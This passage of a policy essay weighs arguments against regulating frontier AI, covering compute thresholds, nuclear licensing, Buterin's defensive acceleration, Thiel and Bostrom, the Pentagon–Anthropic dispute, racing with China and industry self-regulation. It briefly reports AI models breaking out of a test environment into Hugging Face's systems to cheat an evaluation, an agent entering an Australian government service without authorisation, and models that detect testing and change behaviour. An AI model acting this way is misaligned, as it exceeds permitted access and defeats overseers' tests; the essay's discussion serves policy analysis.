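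R1 and o1 also exposed a different weakness in thresholds based on training computation, which do not count the computing power a finished model uses each time it runs. Both models work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better with more computing power. A user can therefore get more capability out of them without any further training.

The revenue test in SB 53 also has a gap. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product to sell. A company like that could train a very dangerous model without earning enough revenue to trigger the heavier duties.

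These are good objections to using one fixed number to decide everything, but they are weaker against using a number to decide which models to examine more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommends the second use. The European Commission can change its threshold and can also designate a model below it. Amodei's June plan similarly uses computation to identify the models that need testing. He accepts the third step of the conflict and limits the fourth to rules whose targets officials can change. Anyone else who makes this argument should be willing to support regular reviews of the threshold and tests of model capabilities.

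### The nuclear comparison

An official who approves a reactor that later melts down will face an inquiry, but one who delays a safe reactor for ten years will probably never be blamed, because nobody can identify the people killed by smoke from the coal plant that ran in its place. Officials who respond to these incentives will be too cautious, and the public may end up less safe. This is also an objection to the third step, since binding rules are a poor answer to a vast harm if they cause more harm than they prevent.

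Thiel complained in his 2025 interview with Douthat that other countries defer to America's drug and nuclear regulators, which spreads those regulators' caution around the world. Amodei makes a similar complaint about drugs, which typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates are ineffective or unsafe. He expects AI to produce better drugs and wants regulators to approve them faster. But he doesn't extend this argument to AI itself, where he is more afraid that regulators will miss serious risks.

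Nuclear power has probably saved many lives. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, mainly by replacing coal. American reactor licensing has been slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing its application for design approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the application for review in March 2017 and certified the design in January 2023.

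Researchers disagree about how much of the industry's trouble comes from regulation. Ten months after the certification, NuScale and its first customers cancelled their project in Idaho, whose estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two reactors in 2008, got their licence in 2012, and brought the second into service in 2024. Licensing took only four of those sixteen years, and the project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

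Eash-Gates and colleagues examined five decades of American construction data in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" expenses, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. This weakens the claim that safety rules alone caused the industry's decline, but regulation still accounts for some of the soft costs, because builders hire some supervisors to show that they are following the rules.

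Even if regulation did most of the damage, the comparison with nuclear power only partly applies to AI. The worst reactor accident can ruin a region, but the rest of the world survives and can weigh that loss against the deaths from coal. A leader who thinks AI could kill everyone has to weigh a far larger loss. The benefits of AI could also be enormous, so an over-cautious regulator might prevent it from saving millions of lives. But this is a prediction about a future agency, since the American and British testing bodies cannot block a model.

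Legislators can also reduce regulators' incentive to be too cautious. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. A leader who fears over-caution could ask for the same duty in an AI law, along with deadlines for decisions. Amodei would limit the government's power to four risks and add protection against arbitrary decisions. OpenAI's plan guards more firmly against delay by letting a company release its model if the evaluator misses a deadline, but it would also allow the release of a dangerous model if an underfunded evaluator fell behind.

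### Evidence first

Until 2026, Anthropic's answer to most of these difficulties was to support transparency laws first, so that legislators could use developers' disclosures to write narrow rules against proven dangers. Amodei traces the problem to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In the January essay he wanted any rules to "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done", and he said that an honest search for evidence must leave open the possibility of finding that there is no danger.

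People who hold this position accept every step of the conflict but postpone the last. The position is reasonable, since disclosure burdens companies little and few people in 2023 could have written a good test for a model like Mythos. But it works only if companies disclose what matters, and campaigners doubt that they do. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter to the Senate, which said that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models and that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They did not document this in the letter. The government has not been very open either. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and had still not published it when CBS News' *White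 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month.

The other requirement is a trigger. Somebody has to say in advance what evidence would be enough to justify regulation, or the answer can remain "not yet" forever. Amodei's condition was that the risks should become "more definite", which left him to decide when they had. To his credit, he called for binding regulation in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, which he would have had little reason to do if he had been using the argument as an excuse. But if governments are now a year behind, as he fears, a trigger written into law a year earlier would have helped a great deal.

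Such a trigger would not have been hard to write. The British institute measures whether models can carry out a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled person 20 hours. A transparency law could have required licensing once independent testers saw a model complete that attack on its own. Amodei has not proposed anything this definite for the next stage either. He thinks AI may come to resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft, which could call for much stricter measures, but he does not specify what finding would trigger them.

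### Mistakes that cannot be undone

All five are arguments for waiting, whether until officials learn more, the technology settles down or the evidence comes in. Waiting is sensible when people can correct an early mistake, as a car maker does by recalling a faulty car. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the model, because anyone may have kept a copy.

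Lawmakers also have little time to correct course. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, lawmakers who first see a dangerous skill in a closed model have about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar skill. If Congress needs several years to pass a law, it will be too late unless it acts before it has that evidence.

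The best reply is that dangerous systems have so far shown warning signs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. People survived the incident and could study it, and Obernolte cited it the same week as a reason to support the American testing centre. If every catastrophe comes after smaller accidents like this one, waiting for evidence is much less dangerous than it looks.

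Nobody can promise that testing will reveal a dangerous model in time. The British institute is studying whether models can tell that they are being tested and change their behaviour. A model that could do this well might pass every test until it was in a position to do serious harm, so its results would not be reliable evidence that it was safe.

Bad rules can also last a long time, as critics of nuclear licensing point out, but people can change or repeal them as long as they are alive and in control. Congress eventually changed the nuclear regulator's mission, and Biden's executive order on AI lasted only 15 months. Musk would have the government step in only after a company ignores a known problem, so he needs a reason to think someone will find the problem in time to fix it.

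## The case that regulation would add to the danger

Some critics of regulation accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but think state control would make some kind of catastrophe more likely. Buterin and Thiel both fear that the fight against dangerous technology could end in an unaccountable government, whose bad rules people could not repeal. Other critics expect domestic rules to let a less careful country take the lead, or licensing to leave AI with a few companies that depend on government favour.

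### Defensive acceleration

Buterin set out his view in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Andreessen published a manifesto in praise of technology. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm and thinks that delaying technology usually does great harm. But he considers AI a special case because it is a new kind of mind that could surpass the human mind. He wrote that some people would survive a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic and could rebuild, whereas a hostile superintelligent AI might leave no survivors.

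Buterin is also afraid of what a government could do with AI that works as intended. The Chinese proverb "the sky is high, the emperor is far away" describes an old limit on tyranny, which is that a ruler cannot watch everyone and has to rely on local officials who may not do as he wants. AI could watch everyone. OpenAI was serving over 100 million customers with 500 employees at the time, and Buterin thought similar automation might let 500 people, or even five, control a whole country. A robot army would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as human soldiers sometimes do, and a regime with these tools might never lose power.

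Buterin's answer to both fears is defensive acceleration, which favours protective technologies that work without a central authority. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and have helped its cantons keep power. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he matched defences to three ways an AI might take over. Better computer security would guard against hacking, air filters and fast vaccines would protect people from an engineered plague, and tools for checking claims would counter mass persuasion.

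Such defences take a long time to build. Critics in the AI safety movement told Buterin that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that, so society also had to slow the dangerous work. He called this the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay and worked out which regulation he would support if the critics were right. He worried that legislators tend to write ordinary safety laws for the technology of the day, as with SB 1047's reliance on the cost of training. He also worried that such laws would by default exempt the country's own military and the companies that work closely with it, although he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

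His first choice is legal liability. He would start with users, because they decide what a system does. Many users could never pay for a large disaster, so he would extend liability to the companies that build models or offer them as a service. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and does catastrophic harm with it. Under that rule, Hugging Face could have owed compensation if the OpenAI models that broke into its systems in July 2026 had used those systems to cause a catastrophe. The rule would give every hospital and power company a strong reason to secure its machines, though it seems hard on the victim of a break-in. Liability still does nothing to deter extinction, which is the worst case.

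If liability proved too weak, Buterin would turn to an emergency cut in the world's computing power. In one version, manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware, but not home computers, with a chip that lets it run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could keep an army's computers running while switching off everyone else's. This would prevent military exemptions more firmly than an ordinary law could.

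The scheme would let any one of the three bodies stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which is a drawback for someone who distrusts central authority. A country that makes its own hardware could also leave the chip out. Buterin concedes that both measures have loopholes and would work only temporarily, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. But his distrust of the state has led him to propose rules that bind the state as well as companies, so it does not support leaders who want no rules at all.

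### Thiel's world state and Bostrom's urn

Thiel has made a more sweeping argument, in religious language. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power shortly before the end of the world. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel discussed two stories from the early twentieth century in which such a man comes to rule everyone. Neither story convincingly explains why people submit to him.

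Thiel thinks fear could lead people to accept tyranny. People have known since 1945 that technology could destroy civilisation, and a politician who talked about that danger constantly could offer safety in exchange for obedience. To stop anyone from building dangerous AI, Thiel said, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". People would have no other country to escape to, which reminded him of East Germany, and the AI might still go wrong. He thinks halting technology would also lead to tyranny in another way, because people become nastier to one another when the economy stops growing.

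Peter Thiel developed the idea in four lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns against superhuman AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the figure's "legionnaires". He considered the United States the natural centre of both a world state and resistance to it, and he declined to give his audience a formula for what to do. According to SpaceDaily, he also saw tax treaties and financial surveillance as signs that a world government had begun to emerge.

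Thiel was answering an argument that Bostrom made in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People were lucky with nuclear weapons, because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, the world would have about 8,000 such people.

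His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping individuals before they act and at making states cooperate even when vital interests are at stake. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. To show what the policing might involve, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that an AI monitors for suspicious behaviour. He does not claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

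Bostrom warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He wrote little about these dangers because he thought people already appreciated them. Thiel thinks people neglect them, and this is his main reason for fearing a world state more than a technological disaster. He told the Hoover Institution that people should worry more about the Antichrist "because no one's worried about it". Even if people do neglect the danger, that is only a reason to pay it more attention, and it does not make a world state more likely than the disasters everyone discusses.

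Bostrom's collars also have little relevance to frontier AI at present. A handful of companies train the most capable models in large data centres, which a government can inspect without reading anyone's keystrokes. Such inspection will get harder. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, the rate Epoch AI estimated, it will fall about 180-fold in five years. Small groups might then be able to train a model that once needed a data centre. If Buterin's defences aren't ready by then, people who fear extinction may have to accept something closer to Bostrom's policing.

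Anyone who shares Thiel's fear has a reason to regulate early, while regulation still means only inspecting a few buildings. Bostrom expects that if attackers had destroyed a few great cities with easily made nuclear weapons, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. People would most likely come to accept the state Thiel describes after a disaster, so a modest rule that prevents the disaster also protects their freedom.

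Thiel could reply that a national rule would not bind foreign developers, so its supporters will soon ask for a global one. They may well, but countries can agree on a global rule without forming a global state. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties, and the governments that signed those treaties remain independent.

Lichtenberg (2026) objects in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel's framework shuts down debate. If people who regulate AI serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. Without the theology, Thiel's argument is strong against worldwide surveillance but weak against testing a few companies' models.

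### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments want to use AI as well as control it, and in 2026 the American government punished Anthropic for limiting how its AI could be used. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a court opinion. In January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. The company refused two days later.

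On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, a label that bars the military and its contractors from using it. His department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which reached different conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation", but she left it free to stop buying Claude (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government broke the law by going beyond the contract, when it ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do unrelated business with the company.

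In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, two to one, a parallel designation under a different law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and not because Anthropic supported more regulation of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and that its lawyers wrote that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the court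 would probably agree to rehear it.

The Pentagon's side of the dispute deserves some sympathy. The majority held that the president and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance military risks, and many people who distrust the state would not want a private company to have a veto over the army either. But the Pentagon could have avoided that veto by buying a different model, and if Lin is right, it went much further to punish the company for refusing.

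That is a good reason to be careful about giving this government the power to block models. An official who can hold up a release could demand that a company drop its limits on surveillance, and the company would lose far more than a contract by refusing. But the absence of AI regulation did not protect Anthropic from Hegseth. The appeals court upheld his decision against the company under a procurement law.

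Limits on the state would protect companies better. Congress could set up a licensing office independent of the military, allow it to refuse licenses only on a few listed grounds, and let companies appeal quickly to a court. It could also restrict the government's own use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that the public would not have to depend on a company's contract terms. Amodei seems to see no contradiction in wanting both regulation of companies and limits on the state. He asked the same government, three months after Hegseth's decision, to take on the power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

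### Foreign rivals

A country's rules do not bind developers elsewhere. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the most dangerous models may come from whoever takes the least care. Sacks uses this argument against a slowdown. Buterin accepts part of it, writing in *d/acc* that when nobody has total control, whoever "cheats" the most and finds a deniable way to keep advancing will get ahead.

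The basic arithmetic needs only two numbers. Suppose a careful country's developers are L months ahead, and a law makes them pause for P months while a rival continues at full speed. Their lead after the pause is:

L − P

With a lead of six months, a three-month pause leaves them three months ahead, and a nine-month pause puts them three months behind.

Nobody knows exactly how long the lead is. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models trailed by four to seven months, but the finding covered only cyber skills, and companies in either country may have better unreleased models.

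Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of catastrophe depends on which country first builds a certain kind of dangerous model. If the careful country does, the chance is 10%, minus one percentage point for every month it has paused to work on safety. If its rival does, the chance is 20%. In one case, the careful country's lead is exactly six months. In the other, its lead is equally likely to be any length from two to ten months, which also averages six.

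| Length of pause | Risk if the lead is exactly 6 months | Risk if the lead is 2 to 10 months | Risk if the rival pauses equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 months | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 months | 7% | 8.6% | 7% |
| 5 months | 5% | 10.6% | 5% |
| 8 months | 20% | 15.5% | 2% |

A five-month pause halves the risk if the lead is exactly six months. If the lead is uncertain, there is a three-in-eight chance that it is shorter than five months and the rival gets ahead. The overall risk is then:

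(5/8 × 5%) + (3/8 × 20%) ≈ 10.6%

That is slightly worse than not pausing. When the length of the lead is uncertain, the safest pause is two months, the shortest the lead could be. But the result depends heavily on how reckless the rival is. If the rival had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the five-month pause would still cut the overall risk to about 8.8%.

If the rival also pauses, for R months, the lead becomes L − P + R. If both sides pause for the same time, the lead does not change and every month of safety work counts. The agreement does not have to work perfectly. If the rival promises five months and secretly restarts after three, the careful country loses two months of its lead, a loss it can absorb even if that lead is the shortest possible. In this example, inspectors would need to catch cheating within about two months, which is easier than making cheating impossible.

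The example overstates the harm of a pause if the rival learns partly by copying the leader's released models, because the rival would then slow down when the leader did. It also overstates the value of a lead, because it is only about who develops the technology first. Bostrom points out that caution by one developer helps little if careless ones soon follow with the same technology. A country with a three-month lead has only three months to prepare before the careless rival's model arrives.

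Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of centralised power. He would rather limit everyone equally and do the hard work of getting countries to cooperate. He counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far, though he does not expect any policy that restrains technology to work forever.

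Competition with China is therefore a good reason to oppose a long pause by one country, but a poor reason to oppose a disclosure law or a two-week test, which would use up very little of the lead. Hassabis's test for entry to the American market would also apply to any Chinese model sold there. If careless rivals are the main danger, an agreement with them is worth at least as much as staying ahead of them, so leaders who reject such an agreement should explain why inspectors could not catch cheating in time.

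### Licences and concentrated power

Licensing could make frontier AI safer but also leave fewer companies in control of it. A $20 million review would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one, so it would hurt new competitors more than established companies. Licensed companies would also have a strong incentive to stay on good terms with the officials who grant the licences. After what happened to Anthropic, some might agree to uses of AI that they would otherwise refuse.

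In 2023 Buterin warned that top-down regulation might lower the risk of extinction while raising the risk of permanent totalitarian rule. He had run nine small online polls asking whether people would rather let one organisation monopolise advanced AI for a decade or delay it by a decade for everyone. The organisation was a company, a government or an international body, depending on the poll. A majority preferred delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven. His respondents are not a random sample of the public, but one would not expect them to favour delay. He wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI might be more popular than licensing, because a ban gives nobody a monopoly.

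Keeping the state out would not spread power widely either. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI now, even though no license is required. Buterin's experience with Ethereum makes him doubt that many rival AIs would keep one another in check, as some opponents of central control hope. Ethereum's community had to make a deliberate effort to cut the share of the network relying on a program called Prysm from above 70% to under 45%. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead of its rivals before anyone had time to respond.

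The risk of concentration is a good reason to oppose expensive licences with vague conditions, and a better reason to oppose a single international project to build superintelligence, which Buterin thinks would naturally become a minimal world government. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by exempting small developers, paying for the tests and publishing the standard models must meet. Liability carries much less of this risk because it doesn't require companies to get an official's permission to release a model.

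Some leaders want to spread power by publishing the most capable models, but nobody could recall those models if they proved dangerous. Someone who fears both extinction and monopoly has more reason to support a limit that applies equally to everyone, as Buterin does. Such a limit would be stricter than most licences.

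## What these leaders propose instead of ordinary regulation

To stop companies from releasing dangerous models, leaders who distrust ordinary regulation mainly propose company safety policies, pledges to governments, an industry standards body, review by rivals, liability backed by insurance, and licences for only the largest models. These proposals differ in who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them, what happens to a company that doesn't, and which developers are exempt.

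### Company policies and pledges

Company safety policies set capability thresholds. The developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must add certain safeguards before release, and may have to stop training if it can't add them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

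These policies can change what a company does. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters against weapons advice and tighter protection for the model's weights. Anthropic's tests had not shown that the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold, but the company could no longer rule it out.

The weakness is that the same company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, decides whether the model passed and can rewrite the policy. OpenAI's 2025 version lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change. That is understandable for one company, but if every developer had such a clause, the least careful could lower the standard for all of them.

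California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the policies they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But each developer still sets its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

Companies have also made pledges to governments, usually with no penalty for breaking them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold that each company would set for itself. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did not sign. According to PauseAI (2025), a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, Google also promised to test models before deploying them, with outside evaluators "as appropriate", and to be open about the results. PauseAI accused Google of breaking that promise, but its only recourse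 was to write Hassabis a letter.

Companies have more reason to cooperate when officials hold other powers over them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily show the government their unreleased models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. The same month, his administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to customers the government had vetted.

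Leaders who fear arbitrary government should prefer a written rule to this arrangement. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and cited it in arguing for a standards body.

### How American brokers police themselves

Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

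FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals from members it has punished. It can also punish brokers itself if FINRA is too lenient.

Even with SEC oversight, FINRA has many critics. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay one occasionally than spend what compliance costs. SLCG Economic Consulting reviewed the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokers "restricted" and found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, but FINRA had applied it to none. SLCG isn't a neutral judge, because it advises lawyers who bring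 securities cases, but it is still hard to explain why FINRA labeled no brokers at all.

Musk called Hassabis's proposal "a thoughtful framework overall", and Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Three AI companies have since started work on a weaker version. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three meant to launch it without government oversight.

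| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | The companies' September plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public | Nobody at first; later, anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Nobody |
| Who oversees it | The SEC | The US government | No public body |
| Who governs it | A board on which public members outnumber industry's | A board with an independent majority | Undecided |
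| Who checks | FINRA's examiners, who can demand members' records | The body's own testers, up to 30 days before release | Outside testers and certified auditors; the body may also run tests |
| What follows a breach | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Nothing at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |
| Who stays outside | Investment advisers, whom the SEC or the states regulate | Developers of models not released in the US | Meta and many open-source developers, at least at first |

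### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tentatively named their proposed body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). According to the fullest account, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's article (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), the body would turn the companies' earlier safety promises into specific standards, write rules for reporting accidents and certify independent auditors.

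In late September its working group was still discussing possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. It had not settled the rules for membership or how to divide testing with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By 20 October, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company were working on different versions of voluntary self-regulation, according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

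The three founders had wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order, but the order did not win enough support inside the administration. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), and Huang also opposed new rules. According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further. The lack of federal oversight is therefore not good evidence that the founders designed the body to avoid it.

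The Standards Authority would lack the compulsory membership that makes FINRA work. A broker cannot resign from FINRA and keep trading with the public, but a developer that dislikes a finding could leave the Authority and release its model the next day. The remaining members could criticise the developer, or customers could insist on certified models. That might sway a company that sells to banks, but perhaps not one that gives its models away.

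Funding is another problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the issuers of the bonds they rated, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that only neutral money pay for writing the standards, while industry pays for shared testing equipment. It also warns that the body would need guaranteed access to models. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements.

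Critics of self-regulation doubt that better design would be enough. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, stresses the need to make AI companies take decisions in the public interest. A company's directors answer to its investors, and a body of such companies has no reason to demand a delay that would hurt all of them. Bill Gates also says self-regulation is not enough. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has instead accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and he asks who gets to write the rules.

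Supporters of an industry body usually reply that it can start sooner than a government agency. Companies can hire testers and share models without waiting for Congress, and they already employ most of the people who know how to do the work. An imperfect body that starts in January may be worth more than a good agency that starts in 2030. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, understands this pragmatic argument but wants independent audits and a precise timetable for making the rules compulsory.

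Industry may be only slightly faster than government, though. In July, Hassabis hoped to have the body he proposed running before the end of the year, but within ten weeks the target had slipped to perhaps early 2027. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics service without authorisation. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that by 10 November the Australian government had announced plans for a new AI regulator, compulsory risk assessments and outside evaluation of models. Parliaments take longer to give a regulator powers than companies take to form an industry body, but developers would have to obey the rules Australia plans.

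A voluntary body can also stay voluntary for decades. American power companies set up an organisation in 1968 to write reliability rules for the electricity grid. Congress made such rules compulsory only in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people. Supporters of the Standards Authority who expect it to become compulsory should therefore ask Congress to set a date for that now, which would not delay the Authority's launch.

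### Rivals as inspectors

Musk's July plan needs no new organisation. Company heads would hold regular calls, and each company would give its competitors a week or two to examine a model before its release. The government would act only if the developer ignored a problem that someone had flagged. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk thought "competitors can keep each other honest" and wanted the system to begin "immediately".

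Having rival companies inspect each other's unreleased models would go beyond what they do now. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not share unreleased models. Musk's xAI is not a member. Rivals would make good inspectors because they have the engineers and computers to examine a frontier model and would be eager to find faults in it.

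But Musk did not say what would count as unsafe, so each reviewer would apply its own standard. Developers who did not join the calls would escape review. The review would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before rivals would have had their week or two to review them.

Whether rivals would be honest depends on what they gain by reporting a flaw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies A and B have each examined the other's next model and found a dangerous flaw. Reporting it delays the rival's release, which costs the rival $6 billion and brings the reporting company $4 billion in extra sales. In the right-hand column, a public agency also fines a company $5 billion if it finds out that the company hid a rival's flaw. The agency has an even chance of finding out, so silence costs $2.5 billion on average.

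| What the companies do | Result for A and B, no penalty ($ billion) | Result for A and B, penalty for silence ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 0 and 0 | −2.5 and −2.5 |
| Only A reports | +4 and −6 | +4 and −8.5 |
| Only B reports | −6 and +4 | −8.5 and +4 |
| Both report | −2 and −2 | −2 and −2 |

If the companies meet only once, Musk is right. No matter what B does, A does better by reporting, because +4 is better than 0 and −2 is better than −6. The same is true for B.

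But the two companies will compete over many releases. If B responds to A's first report by reporting every flaw it finds from then on, A gains $4 billion once and then loses $2 billion on each later release, so the gain is gone after two releases. Companies that expect to compete for longer than that, without knowing which release will be the last, make more money if both keep quiet. They would not need to discuss it. Retaliation would come quickly, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released new models within about a month in the summer of 2026.

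With the penalty, both companies do better by reporting, because mutual silence costs each of them $2.5 billion per release and mutual reporting costs $2 billion. Any expected penalty above $2 billion would have the same effect, but fines on the scale of SB 53's $1 million would be too small.

The table leaves out the value a company places on its own survival. For the invented $1 trillion company described earlier, avoiding a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction was worth about $1 billion. At that rate, the truce would fail even without any penalty if each of the two flaws carried more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. Rivals might therefore report the most dangerous flaws but keep quiet about lesser ones, such as those that would help criminals rob a bank.

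The table is also the same if the flaws are imaginary. When everyone believes a report, inventing a flaw earns the same $4 billion as finding one. Suppose instead that a neutral tester exposes nine false reports in ten, and each exposure costs the liar $500 million. The average result of lying is then:

(1/10 × $4 billion) − (9/10 × $0.5 billion) = −$0.05 billion

Lying no longer pays, though only just. A long truce would discourage false alarms as well, but only by discouraging true ones.

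Something like this happened with boilers. In 1971 an executive of McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of a safety device that shuts off a boiler's fuel, also sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The company helped obtain an official letter from the society suggesting that a small competitor's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law.

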